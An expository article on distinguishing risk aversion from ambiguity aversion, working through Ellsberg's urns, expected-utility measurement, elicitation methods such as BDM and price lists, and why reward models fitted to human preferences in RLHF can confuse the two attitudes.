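# Separating risk aversion from ambiguity aversion in human preferences used for reward modelling

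## Known odds, unknown odds and the reward model's problem

Risk aversion is a dislike of gambles with known odds, and ambiguity aversion is a further dislike of gambles with unknown odds. Economists and psychologists have studied both for more than sixty years, mostly with bets on coloured balls. They distinguish the two because a person can have either without the other.

The distinction also matters in machine learning. Developers of AI systems collect human judgements, fit a function called a reward model to them, and then train a system to score well on that function. Many of the options that people judge have uncertain results. Someone who rejects such an option may dislike the gamble, distrust the odds, or place little value on its possible results. A reward model fitted only to that person's choice can reflect the wrong reason for it.

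### Lotteries, acts and expected utility

A lottery is an option whose outcomes have known probabilities, such as a fair coin flip for 100 or nothing. An act is an option whose outcome depends on which state of the world is true, whether or not anyone knows the probabilities of those states. Taking an umbrella on a long walk, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is an act because the result depends on whether it rains. An act whose states have known probabilities amounts to a lottery, but Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in their survey *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, observe that most uncertainty outside gambling halls comes without objective probabilities.

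The simplest way to value a lottery is by its expected value: multiply each outcome by its probability and add up. The coin flip for 100 or nothing has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50. Plenty of people would rather have a sure 40, though, and expected value has no room for them. Expected utility does. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the idea in 1738, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put it on a formal footing in 1944. Each outcome x first gets a utility u(x), and the person ranks lotteries by the average of the utilities:

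expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If going from 0 to 50 adds more utility than going from 50 to 100, a person will prefer a sure 50 to a coin flip between 0 and 100. The curvature of the utility function u therefore represents their attitude to risk.

For acts without stated odds, the classical answer is the statistician Leonard Savage's, from 1954. He showed that a person whose choices obey certain axioms behaves as if she had her own probability for every state and ranked acts by expected utility using those probabilities. She then treats an unknown chance just like a known one. The economist Frank Knight thought something similar about behaviour, although people often cite his 1921 distinction between "risk" and "uncertainty" against this view. Machina and Siniscalchi quote him to the effect that a person facing a one-off event forms an estimate and then feels about it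 as she would about any other probability.

### Ellsberg's two urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, ambiguity, and the Savage axioms*, challenged this position with a thought experiment. Two urns hold 100 balls each, all of them red or black. The known urn has 50 of each colour. The unknown urn could have any mix, from no red balls to 100. You choose an urn and a colour, someone draws a ball from that urn, and you win $100 if the colour matches and nothing otherwise.

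People typically do not care which colour they bet on. They do care about the urn: they would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and they would also rather bet on black from the known urn than on black from the unknown one. Taken together, these two preferences rule out any single probability for red. Write p for the probability that a person gives to drawing red from the unknown urn. If she ranks bets by expected utility, her preference on red means

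½u(100) + ½u(0) > p·u(100) + (1 − p)·u(0),

which holds only if p is below ½. Her preference on black means, by the same steps, that 1 − p is below ½. The two chances would then add up to less than one.

All the bets have the same two prizes, so the contradiction requires only that u rank winning above losing. The curvature of u cannot produce the pattern, which means risk aversion does not explain why people prefer the known urn. Ellsberg attributed the preference to the quality of the information about the odds, which he took to depend on its amount, type, reliability and "unanimity". Later models make the idea precise by treating ambiguity as uncertainty about which probabilities apply.

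The decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued in 1961 that the preference for known odds is a mistake. He used a three-colour version of the problem, but his argument carries over to two urns. If a person flips a coin to decide which colour to bet on and then bets on the unknown urn, the chance of winning is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever the share p of one colour in the urn. On this argument, there is no reason to pay extra for the known urn. Machina and Siniscalchi also report a 1963 reply by K. R. W. Brewer, who held that the argument works only if the person may choose freely between betting on an event and betting on its opposite. That condition is easy to meet with urns, but it fails for a patient, who cannot bet on her treatment not working.

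The share of people who choose as Ellsberg expected is less settled than the fame of his example suggests. Oechssler and Roomets (2015), in *A test of mechanical ambiguity*, surveyed 40 experimental studies and found that, on average, slightly more than half of the subjects were classed as ambiguity averse. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed the choices of 154 subjects who divided a budget among three states of the world, one with a known probability of one third and two with unknown probabilities that added up to two thirds. The average subject showed mild ambiguity aversion, but a model with an ambiguity attitude better explained the choices of 42.9 percent of subjects, and a model with a single set of equal probabilities better explained those of 44.8 percent.

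*What I Disbelieve* (2026) reports a much lower figure, with only 6.4 percent of participants showing ambiguity aversion when asked to express degrees of disbelief. The experimenters suggest that the classic result may be partly due to the usual experimental set-up, and they acknowledge that their own simplified task may have affected their result. A measure of disbelief may also miss ambiguity aversion that shows up only in choices, since a person can find red and black equally hard to believe in and still not want to bet on the unknown urn.

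The form of the question affects how much ambiguity aversion people show, even when money is at stake. Machina and Siniscalchi cite three studies in which ambiguity aversion shrank substantially, but did not vanish, when subjects priced each bet separately instead of choosing between the two. Anyone who collects judgements for a reward model makes a similar choice, knowingly or not, between having people rate options separately and having them compare options directly.

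### One respondent, two values

Both attitudes are easiest to define through the certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person finds exactly as good as an uncertain option. A person is risk averse towards a lottery if her certainty equivalent for it is below its expected value. She is ambiguity averse if she values a bet on the unknown urn below the same bet on the known urn, whichever colour she bets on.

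A hypothetical respondent values a bet that pays 100 or 0 at 25 when she knows the odds are even. The expected value is 50, so she is quite strongly risk averse. She values the same bet on the unknown urn at 21.76, whether her colour is red or black, so she is also ambiguity averse. The drop from 25 to 21.76 is small compared with the drop from 50 to 25.

The condition about colours is needed to distinguish ambiguity aversion from a belief about what the urn contains. If she had valued a bet on red from the unknown urn at 21.76 and a bet on black at 28, she might simply believe that the urn holds more black balls. An analyst who sees only a low price for a bet on one colour cannot tell whether ambiguity aversion or such a belief explains it.

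A person can also have one attitude without the other. Someone who values the known bet at its full 50 and the unknown bet at 45 on either colour is ambiguity averse but not risk averse. Someone who values both bets at 25 is as risk averse as the respondent but indifferent to ambiguity. People can also prefer the unknown bet. Ellsberg expected many to do so when the chance of winning is small, as with a bet on one colour out of ten, because an unknown chance might turn out to be much better than 10 percent.

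Suppose an analyst knows only that she values the unknown-urn bet at 21.76. He assumes even odds, since nothing favours either colour, and concludes that she gives up 28.24 of the expected value to avoid risk. The true figure is 25, so he thinks she is more risk averse than she is. If he had to choose for her between a sure 23 and a bet paying 100 or 0 on a fair coin, he would take the 23, because he thinks any even bet of this size is worth 21.76 to her. She would take the coin bet, which is worth 25 to her. Asking her about the unknown urn again would not help, because she would give the same answer. He needs to ask her about a bet with known odds as well, and to use a model that represents ambiguity aversion separately from risk aversion. The smooth ambiguity model does this with a function, φ, that acts on expected utilities.

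### From judgements to a trained system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) is a textbook on RLHF, the method that made reward models prominent. Usually, a person reads two answers that a language model has written to the same prompt and picks the better one. Raters sometimes also mark how much better it is, on scales of up to eight points, but developers have often kept only which answer was preferred before training.

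The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number, the score r. Developers fit it with a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

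Once they have the scores, developers train the language model to write answers with high expected reward. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, which keeps it from writing nonsense that scores highly. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model, alongside imitating good examples and practising on problems with checkable answers. It remains the main stage that uses human preferences.

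Expected reward has the same form as expected utility. Lambert describes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as the theoretical justification for building such functions, but doubts that real raters meet its assumptions. If a rater does meet them for lotteries, and the scores apply to outcomes and match her utilities, the trained system will turn down the lotteries she would turn down. It will not reproduce her dislike of unknown odds, because it needs a single probability of red to compute an expectation, and when that probability is one half, the two urns offer the same bet. Her dislike can affect such a system only by distorting the scores or the probabilities.

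Reward models for language usually score whole answers rather than outcomes, so the score combines a rater's dislike of unknown odds with everything else she thought of the answer. This is harmless while the model scores answers like the ones she saw, but it becomes a problem when the stakes are similar and the odds are well established, because her choice between two texts doesn't show which part of her judgment should carry over.

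A related error, involving risk, has appeared in simulation. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) had simulated users compare actions for a robot moving among pedestrians. Each action had a range of possible outcomes, with occasional collisions. Some users ranked actions by expected utility. Others followed cumulative prospect theory, a descriptive model in which people feel losses more than gains and give rare events too much weight. The researchers then fitted reward functions to the comparisons. When users followed prospect theory, a learner that assumed expected utility made worse choices in new scenes than one that allowed for the users' attitude to risk, and it remained worse as the number of comparisons grew. Tung and colleagues suggest that the first learner had represented the attitude to risk as a difference in the value of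 the outcomes.

The results are preliminary, no human took part, and the expected-utility learner was limited to a linear utility function, so it had little chance of accounting for the users' attitudes any better. The experiment also involved no ambiguity, because the simulation supplied the probabilities. But the mechanism does not depend on which attitude is missing, since a learner that cannot represent an attitude attributes the attitude's effects to something else.

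The problem arises in ordinary medical advice. Suppose a rater compares two answers to a patient's question. One recommends tablets that reliably give partial relief. The other recommends a procedure that either cures the condition or does nothing. Some specialists put its success rate at 25 percent and others at 75, which is the kind of disagreement Ellsberg meant by a lack of unanimity. The rater prefers the tablets. She may value partial relief nearly as much as a cure, and so would refuse the procedure even with a known 50 percent chance of success. She may be willing to accept a known 50 percent chance but be put off by the specialists' disagreement. Or she may believe the 25 percent estimate. The training data record the same preference for tablets over the procedure in all three cases.

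Then a large trial establishes that the success rate is 50 percent. If she had avoided the procedure because its success rate was disputed, she now prefers it. A reward model that attributes her earlier choice to risk aversion will keep favouring the tablets, and will underrate other treatments with well-established odds that she would gladly have tried.

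## Recovering utility from certainty equivalents when the odds are known

To separate a person's risk aversion from her ambiguity aversion, an analyst can start with bets whose odds the person knows. Those bets involve no ambiguity, so if she follows expected utility, her answers depend only on her utility function u. A few well-chosen questions are enough to trace its shape. The procedure relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which states when such a function exists and how freely the analyst can choose its values.

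### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem assumes four axioms about a person's preferences between lotteries. She must be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness), and her preferences must not form a cycle (transitivity). The third axiom, continuity, says that if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is as good to her as B. *Choice under Uncertainty* (Levin, 2006) gives an extreme example in which A is $10, B is nothing and C is death. Continuity then implies that she would risk death for $10 if the risk were small enough. Some people will reject that implication, but the axiom is easier to accept when all the outcomes are sums of money.

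The fourth axiom, independence, is more controversial. It requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds, whatever C is. In the coin-toss example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk*, she gets her pick of A or B on heads and gets C on tails. Independence requires her to pick as she would have without the coin.

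The same is not true of ordinary goods. Levin points out that someone can prefer two Cokes to two Twinkies but still prefer one Coke with two Twinkies to two Cokes with one Twinkie, because people consume the goods in a bundle together. Only one outcome of a lottery happens, so C cannot go well or badly with A.

According to the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a function u on outcomes such that she ranks lotteries by the expected value of u. The set-up also describes every lottery by its final probabilities, so a compound lottery, whose prizes are themselves lotteries, is reduced by multiplying out the probabilities. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes state that this assumes the person cares only about outcomes and can do the multiplication.

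The proof is nearly a recipe for measuring u. For the example respondent, let the best outcome be 100 and the worst be 0. Continuity implies that for any sure amount x there is some chance of winning 100, with 0 otherwise, that she finds exactly as good as x. Independence implies that she always prefers a higher chance of 100 to a lower one, so there is only one such chance. This chance is u(x). She values the even bet on 100 or 0 at 25, so u(25) = ½.

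The analyst now offers her a lottery that pays 100 or 25 at even odds. By independence, the analyst can replace the 25 with a coin flip for 100, which she finds equally good. She then has a ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾ chance of winning 100, which equals the original lottery's expected utility, ½ × 1 + ½ × ½. The same replacement works for any lottery, so a lottery's expected utility is the chance of winning 100 that she finds equally good. Of two lotteries, she prefers the one with the higher equivalent chance.

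### Why two values fix the rest

Setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 was only a convenience. Any function v(x) = a + b·u(x) with b > 0 ranks every lottery in the same order as u, because E[v(x)] = a + b·E[u(x)]. Changing u to v is a positive affine transformation, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

No other kind of change leaves the ranking intact. Suppose that v is some function whose expectation also ranks lotteries as she does. She is indifferent between a sure x and a chance u(x) of winning 100, so the two must have the same expected v:

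v(x) = u(x)·v(100) + (1 − u(x))·v(0) = v(0) + [v(100) − v(0)]·u(x).

This has the form a + b·u(x), with a = v(0) and b = v(100) − v(0). An analyst can therefore choose the utilities of any two outcomes freely, as long as the better one gets the higher number, and the person's preferences then determine all other utilities. From here on, the respondent's utility is scaled so that u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1.

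Choices among sure outcomes determine much less, because any function that rises with money fits her preferences for 56.25 over 25 and 25 over 6.25. An analyst could set u(x) = √(x/100), which gives the three amounts utilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, or u(x) = x/100, which gives 0.5625, 0.25 and 0.0625. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes state the general point that u and √u represent the same preferences when there is no risk, but very different ones when there is. For a bet on 100 or 0 at even odds, x/100 implies a certainty equivalent of 50, and √(x/100) implies 25.

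Lotteries reveal more because they make a person weigh one change against another. If a sure amount c is as good as an even bet on 100 or 0, then u(c) = ½u(100) + ½u(0), which rearranges to

u(100) − u(c) = u(c) − u(0).

The respondent's answer of 25 therefore shows that moving from 0 to 25 adds as much utility as moving from 25 to 100. She can choose between a sure 25 and a sure 100 without comparing those two steps. For the same reason, a rater who ranks only answers whose results are certain gives a developer no evidence about her attitude to risk, no matter how many she ranks.

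### One equation, asked repeatedly

Let a lottery pay x with probability p and y otherwise, and let CE be its certainty equivalent. The person is indifferent between the two, so their utilities are equal:

u(CE) = p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y).

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, based an experiment on this equation. An analyst who knows p and the value of u at both prizes can work out the utility of a third amount from a single answer, then use that amount as a prize in the next question. Becker and colleagues built new wagers from earlier answers in this way, a procedure known as chaining.

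With the respondent, three questions at even odds are enough for a rough curve:

| Lottery at even odds | Her certainty equivalent | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or 0 | 25 | u(25) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 |
| 100 or 25 | 56.25 | u(56.25) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75 |
| 25 or 0 | 6.25 | u(6.25) = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25 |

These steps assume that she follows expected utility, which further questions can test. An even bet on 56.25 or 6.25 has an expected utility of ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.5, the same as the bet on 100 or 0, so she should value it at 25 too. If she gave 32, either at least one of the assumptions would be wrong or she would have answered a question carelessly. To allow this kind of check, Becker and colleagues included pairs of wagers that should receive equal prices.

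An analyst can find the same three points without chaining by keeping the prizes at 100 and 0 and varying the odds. The equation then reduces to u(CE) = p. The respondent values a 25 percent chance of 100 at 6.25, a 50 percent chance at 25 and a 75 percent chance at 56.25. The two methods agree because she weighs probabilities as expected utility requires. Many people do not, and for them the two methods can give different curves.

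Three points leave gaps in the utility curve, which analysts usually fill by assuming a formula. A common choice is the power function, u(x) = (x/100)^α, which already has u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. Her first answer determines the exponent because 0.25^α must equal 0.5, so α = ½ and u(x) = √(x/100). We can check this formula against her other two answers, and both fit, since √0.5625 = 0.75 and √0.0625 = 0.25. Real answers rarely fit exactly, so an analyst would pick the exponent that best fits all of them.

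### Measuring how risk averse she is

Her curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, a shape called concave. A concave u always produces risk aversion, by a result known as Jensen's inequality. For a concave function, the average of the function's values is never higher than its value at the average:

expected value of u(x) ≤ u(expected value of x).

The even bet on 100 or 0 gives the respondent an expected utility of 0.5, while a sure 50 would give her √0.5, or about 0.71, so she prefers the sure 50. Conversely, if a person never prefers a lottery to its expected value, her u must be concave. If she is always indifferent between them, u is a straight line.

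The risk premium is the expected value of a lottery minus its certainty equivalent. Hers is 50 − 25 = 25 for the bet on 100 or 0. But a premium belongs to a particular lottery, and an analyst may want a measure that belongs to the person. The bend in her utility curve, its second derivative u″, seems a natural candidate, except that it doubles if he doubles all her utilities, which changes nothing about her preferences. Dividing by the slope u′ removes the problem. John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow are the economists whose names the resulting coefficient of absolute risk aversion carries:

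A(x) = −u″(x) / u′(x).

Multiplying A(x) by x gives the coefficient of relative risk aversion, R(x) = x·A(x), which has no units and so does not depend on the currency. The respondent has A(x) = 1/(2x), so R(x) = 0.5 at every amount. A power utility function with exponent α has a relative risk aversion of 1 − α, and a linear utility function has a relative risk aversion of zero.

Both coefficients describe how she chooses between bets. Her relative risk aversion is constant, so scaling a bet's prizes scales her certainty equivalent by the same factor. She values an even bet on 50 or 0 at 12.5 and one on 25 or 0 at 6.25, a quarter of the top prize in each case. Her absolute risk aversion falls as x rises, so adding the same sure amount to both prizes lowers her risk premium, which is the bet's expected value minus her certainty equivalent. The premium is 12.5 for the bet on 50 or 0. If both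 prizes rise by 50, to 100 or 50, she values the bet at 72.86 against an expected value of 75, and the premium falls to 2.14.

The last calculation depends on what x stands for. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* treats u as a function of total wealth, so 50 already in the bank should affect a person's choices in the same way as 50 added to both prizes. Here u is a function of the prize alone, which assumes that the respondent considers each bet separately from her savings.

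Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, connected the coefficient to the premium. Suppose that she holds x and faces a small gamble around it, with an average of zero and a variance of σ² (the average squared distance from x). Her premium k is the amount she would give up for certain to avoid the gamble, so u(x − k) equals the expected utility of x plus the gamble. For small changes, the left side is close to u(x) − k·u′(x). The right side is close to u(x) + ½σ²·u″(x), because the gamble's average is zero and only its variance remains. Setting the two equal gives

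k ≈ ½ · A(x) · σ².

An even bet on 60 or 40 has an average of 50 and a variance of 100. Her coefficient of absolute risk aversion at 50 is 0.01, so the formula predicts a premium of 0.50, and the exact premium is 0.51. For the bet on 100 or 0, which has the same average but a variance of 2,500, the formula gives 12.5, half the true premium. Apart from some special cases, the formula is accurate only for small risks. For example, it is exact for a normally distributed lottery if the person's absolute risk aversion is the same at every amount.

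Because the premium in the formula depends on the variance, halving the distance between the prizes cuts it to roughly a quarter. For an even bet on 55 or 45, her premium would be only about 0.13, and an error of half a unit in her answer would be nearly four times as large. Questions with widely separated prizes therefore make her attitude to risk much easier to detect.

### When one person is more risk averse than another

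It might seem that "more risk averse" could mean several things: demanding a better price before taking a gamble, having a more sharply bent utility curve, or having a higher coefficient. Pratt's theorem proves that they coincide. Take two people with utility functions u and v. The following statements are equivalent:

- The person with u has a certainty equivalent no higher than the other's for every lottery.
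- Her u is a concave function of v, that is, u(x) = g(v(x)) with g increasing and concave.
- Her coefficient A(x) is at least as high as the other's at every amount.

The proof takes two short steps. Both people prefer more money to less, so some increasing function g turns v into u. Jensen's inequality, applied to g this time, shows that g lowers the certainty equivalent of every lottery, or leaves it the same, exactly when g is concave. For the coefficients, differentiating u(x) = g(v(x)) twice gives

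A_u(x) = A_v(x) − [g″(v(x)) / g′(v(x))] · v′(x).

Because g′ and v′ are both positive, A_u is at least as large as A_v everywhere exactly when g″ is never positive, which again means that g is concave.

Suppose the respondent has a more cautious neighbour whose utility is the square root of hers, (x/100)^¼. The square root is concave, so by the theorem he never values a lottery more highly than she does. He values the even bet on 100 or 0 at 6.25. His coefficient of absolute risk aversion is 3/(4x), while hers is 1/(2x).

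The theorem requires the comparison to hold for every lottery, and for many pairs of people it doesn't. A third person could value the bet on 100 or 0 at 30 and the bet on 25 or 0 at 5. He is less risk averse than the respondent on the larger bet and more risk averse on the smaller one, so neither is more risk averse overall. An analyst cannot detect this pattern with a single question. Fitting a power function to the one answer rules the pattern out by assumption, since any two power functions can be ranked in risk aversion by their exponents.

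When the ranking does hold, it helps predict other choices. Levin uses it to show that a more risk-averse person will put less of her money into a risky asset if the alternative is safe. He adds in a footnote that if both assets are risky and one is riskier, a person who is more risk averse in Pratt's sense will not necessarily make the more cautious choice.

### Paying people to tell the truth

So far we have assumed that the respondent reports her certainty equivalents truthfully. In practice, a person who owns a bet might ask for more than it is worth to her, as sellers do, or say the first number that occurs to her. Experimenters therefore make her payment depend on her answer, so that she does best by telling the truth.

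The best-known method, the BDM mechanism, comes from the same 1964 experiment by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak and is named after them. In the selling version, the experimenter gives the respondent the bet on 100 or 0 and asks for the lowest price at which she would sell it. A computer then draws a random offer between 0 and 100. If the offer is above her price, she sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise she plays the bet. Her price determines whether she sells but doesn't affect the size of the offer.

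Suppose the bet is worth 25 to her but she asks for 40. If the offer is below 25 or above 40, the exaggeration makes no difference. If it is 32, she keeps a bet worth 25 when she could have had 32. If she instead asks for 15 and the offer is 20, she sells for 20 a bet she values at 25. Asking for exactly 25 avoids both mistakes whatever the offer, so she has no reason to guess what the computer will draw. Zhou and Hey (2017), in *Context matters*, note that the mechanism is equivalent to a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In a buying version, the person states the most she would pay and buys whenever the random price is lower.

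The incentive to answer truthfully is weak when the answer is already close to the truth. If every offer from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the procedure is worth 50.17 to the respondent when she truthfully answers 25. Answering 30 lowers that by only 0.17, and answering 40 by about 1.45. Someone who finds the rules confusing loses little by giving a rough answer, and Zhou and Hey report that such confusion is common.

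Chaining gives her a better reason to misstate her price. If she answers 40 to the first question, the second lottery pays 100 or 40 instead of 100 or 25, and is worth 66.62 to her instead of 56.25. If each question is equally likely to be the one that counts, this gain more than makes up for her loss on the first. She has to know how the analyst constructs the questions, but an observant participant may work it out. *Prince* (Johnson, Baillon and colleagues, 2015) describes an incentive system designed partly to avoid such strategic answers and partly because people find the BDM mechanism opaque. Settling all the lotteries in advance also removes this incentive, as when the prizes stay at 100 and 0 and only the odds vary.

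The main alternative is a price list. Holt and Laury introduced it in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, and Zhou and Hey describe it as possibly the most popular method of all. A participant sees a column of choices in which one side gets steadily better, and she marks her preference in each row. The experimenter then picks a row at random and gives her what she chose there. Her choice in one row doesn't affect what she gets in another, so she does best by choosing what she prefers in each.

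In one of the lists that Zhou and Hey used, each of ten rows offered a choice between a sure amount and a lottery with a 70 percent chance of £15 and otherwise nothing. The sure amount rose in steps of £1.50, from £1.50 to £15. In their example, a participant chooses the lottery when the sure amount is £4.50 or less, and the sure amount when it is £6 or more. Her certainty equivalent is therefore between £4.50 and £6, which is as precise an estimate as this list allows, and well below the lottery's expected value of £10.50. If her utility is a power function, her relative risk aversion is between about 0.61 and 0.70.

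A list of sure amounts can only place the respondent's relative risk aversion within a range. If the amounts rise in steps of 10 and she takes the bet at 20 but the sure amount at 30, the range is 0.42 to 0.57. A second list running from 20 to 30 in steps of 2 would have her switch between 24 and 26, narrowing the range to 0.49 to 0.51. Adding rows makes the estimate more precise, but it does not add a proportional amount of independent evidence. Zhou and Hey suspect that people decide on a switching point and then fill in the other rows to match, so they treat the ten rows of a list as one decision. Crosetto and Filippin, whose work they review, counted each row as a separate observation, which makes an estimate look more certain than it would if the list were treated as one decision.

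The two methods are more alike than they look. Healy's *Explaining the BDM* presents the BDM mechanism as a long list of choices between the bet and each possible offer, with one row drawn at random. The respondent's stated price is the offer at which she switches from the bet to the money. Stating her true value is then her best answer as long as she never chooses a gamble that is plainly worse than another available one. She need not follow expected utility unless she also reduces compound lotteries, which means combining the odds of the random draw with the odds of the bet and judging the whole procedure as one lottery. In that case, only expected utility ensures that her choice in one row is unaffected by the others. This matters for any study that uses these methods to test expected utility.

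Even with sound incentives, different methods can produce different estimates for the same person. They also all require somebody to know p, which is easy in a laboratory and hard elsewhere. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, criticised earlier ways of measuring utility for needing precise probabilities. An analyst who assumed even odds for the unknown urn would put 21.76 and p = ½ into the measuring equation and conclude that u(21.76) = 0.5, when it is about 0.47. A power function fitted to that one answer gives a relative risk aversion of about 0.55 instead of 0.5.

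## When certainty equivalents mismeasure risk attitude

An error in the utility function carries over into any measure of ambiguity aversion built on it. The example respondent values the bet on the unknown urn at 21.76. Since u(21.76) is about 0.47, the bet is as good to her as a known 47 percent chance of winning 100. Ambiguity therefore lowers the equivalent chance by about three percentage points from the known bet's 50 percent. Now suppose a confusing procedure had led her to price the known bet at 31.5 instead of 25. A power function fitted to that answer has an exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.5. Under that function, the unknown bet is equivalent to a 40 percent chance, so ambiguity seems to lower the equivalent chance by ten points, about three times the true figure.

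Carelessness is only one source of such errors. People may also weight probabilities in ways that expected utility does not allow, and their answers depend on how the analyst asks the questions and pays the participants.

### When people weight probabilities

Many people choose as if a stated probability p counted for more or less than p. Economists represent this with a weighting function w, which turns p into a decision weight w(p). Applying w to each prize separately causes trouble. If each side of a coin flip had a weight of 0.25, a person with linear utility would value a flip between 100 and 99 at less than 50. Rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory avoid this by giving w(p) to the better prize and the rest to the worse one. For a bet that pays x with probability p and a smaller gain y otherwise,

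value = w(p)·u(x) + (1 − w(p))·u(y).

Suppose the respondent has a colleague with linear utility, u(x) = x/100, who gives the better prize in an even bet a weight of 0.25. He values the bet on 100 or 0 at 0.25 × 100 = 25, as she does. But he values the bet on 100 or 25 at 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 25 = 43.75, while she values it at 56.25. If an analyst fitted her utility function to his first answer and used it to choose for him between the second bet and a sure 50, the analyst would take the bet, even though he would prefer the 50.

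Asking more questions does not necessarily help. If the colleague's weights are w(p) = p², he values a chance p of winning x, with 0 otherwise, at p²·x. The respondent values it the same, because (p√x)² = p²·x. The two give the same price for every prize and probability as long as the lower prize is 0. Only a bet with a higher minimum, such as one that pays either 100 or 25, can distinguish them.

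Wakker and Deneffe cite studies in which people, on average, overweighted probabilities below one third and underweighted those above it. An analyst who uses 50–50 bets and ignores weighting will therefore tend to find too much curvature in u. For this reason, some researchers have used bets with a one-third chance of the better prize. That reduces the error on average but does not help with a person whose weights differ from the average.

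### Measuring utility without the probabilities

Wakker and Deneffe's tradeoff method avoids the problem by comparing two bets instead of a bet and a sure amount. The analyst chooses two small reference amounts, say 0 and 4, and a starting amount, say 16. He then asks what prize x would make an even bet on x or 0 as good as an even bet on 16 or 4. If the respondent says 36, the analyst replaces 16 with 36 and asks again. She might then say 64, and 100 in a third round.

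If w is the weight she gives to the better prize, her first two answers imply

w·[u(36) − u(16)] = (1 − w)·[u(4) − u(0)]

w·[u(64) − u(36)] = (1 − w)·[u(4) − u(0)].

The right-hand sides are the same, so the left-hand sides are equal, and w cancels. Going from 16 to 36 therefore adds as much utility as going from 36 to 64, or from 64 to 100. The steps grow from 20 to 28 to 36, so each extra unit of money adds less utility for her than the one before.

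The colleague would answer 28, 40 and 52. His weight of 0.25 affects the size of the steps, but every step is 12, so the analyst correctly concludes that his utility is linear. The method works only if the weight stays the same throughout, so the amounts in the sequence must all lie above both reference amounts or all below them.

Since w cancels, the analyst does not need to know it, and Wakker and Deneffe point out that the method also works for events with unknown probabilities, such as the success of an operation. This holds when the event has one fixed weight, which it does not have in the smooth ambiguity model. If the respondent answered the same questions about the unknown urn, her first two steps would add 0.239 and 0.245 to her utility, and the analyst would wrongly treat them as equal. The error is small here, but using known odds avoids it.

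Wakker and Deneffe tried the method in two experiments with hypothetical choices. In one, participants chose between operations without knowing which of two diseases they had, and the outcomes were years of life. In the other, they chose between investments whose returns depended on an election. Excluding people who misunderstood or could not complete the questions left 41 participants in the first experiment and 36 in the second.

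Each participant's tradeoff answers identified outcomes with utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Most participants then stated what chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, would be as good as getting each of these for certain. Someone who follows expected utility would say 25, 50 and 75 percent. The average answers were 36, 56 and 79 percent for money, and 54, 70 and 88 percent for years of life. Certainty equivalents came closer to the tradeoff results, though they suggested significantly more curvature than those results for years of life, but not for money.

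People were more cautious about years of life than about money, although the tradeoff method found similar utility curves for both. Wakker and Deneffe attribute the difference to departures from expected utility, especially an extra preference for certain outcomes. The order of the questions may also have contributed, because the tradeoff questions always came first and the probability questions last.

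### How the question changes the answer

The probability equivalent of a sure amount is the chance of winning that makes a bet as good as that amount. It should agree with the certainty equivalent. If the respondent values an even bet on 100 or 0 at 25, she should answer 50 percent when the analyst later asks what chance of 100 is as good as a sure 25. The colleague should too, because his weighting affects both answers equally.

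Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, ran this test in four experiments, asking each person both questions in one order or the other. They found serious inconsistencies in all four. Probability weighting cannot explain them, for the reason just given. Their preferred explanation is a shift in the reference point. A person who starts from a sure 25 may come to think of it as hers, so that the bet becomes a chance to gain 75 or lose 25. If she dislikes losses, she will demand better odds.

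Prices can also shift with the reference point. Holt and Laury used choices instead because they noted that a high selling price suggests that a person likes risk, while a low buying price suggests that she dislikes it. Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2010), in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, gave 128 people six pricing tasks and six choice tasks. The participants' prices showed risk seeking for unlikely gains and risk aversion for likely ones. This pattern did not appear when they chose between each gamble and its expected value.

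Zhou and Hey compared four methods on the same 96 people. Each person completed 48 price lists, 80 separate choices between lotteries, 54 tasks based on the BDM mechanism and 81 tasks in which they divided tokens between possible states. Zhou and Hey excluded 20 people for whom at least one set of estimates failed. For the other 76, they fitted an expected utility model with a power utility function to the answers from each method. The last column below converts the median relative risk aversion into a value for an even bet on 100 or 0.

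| Method | Median relative risk aversion | Implied value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Price lists | 0.17 | 43 |
| BDM-based tasks | 0.33 | 36 |
| Separate choices | 0.54 | 23 |
| Dividing tokens | 1.05 | 0 |

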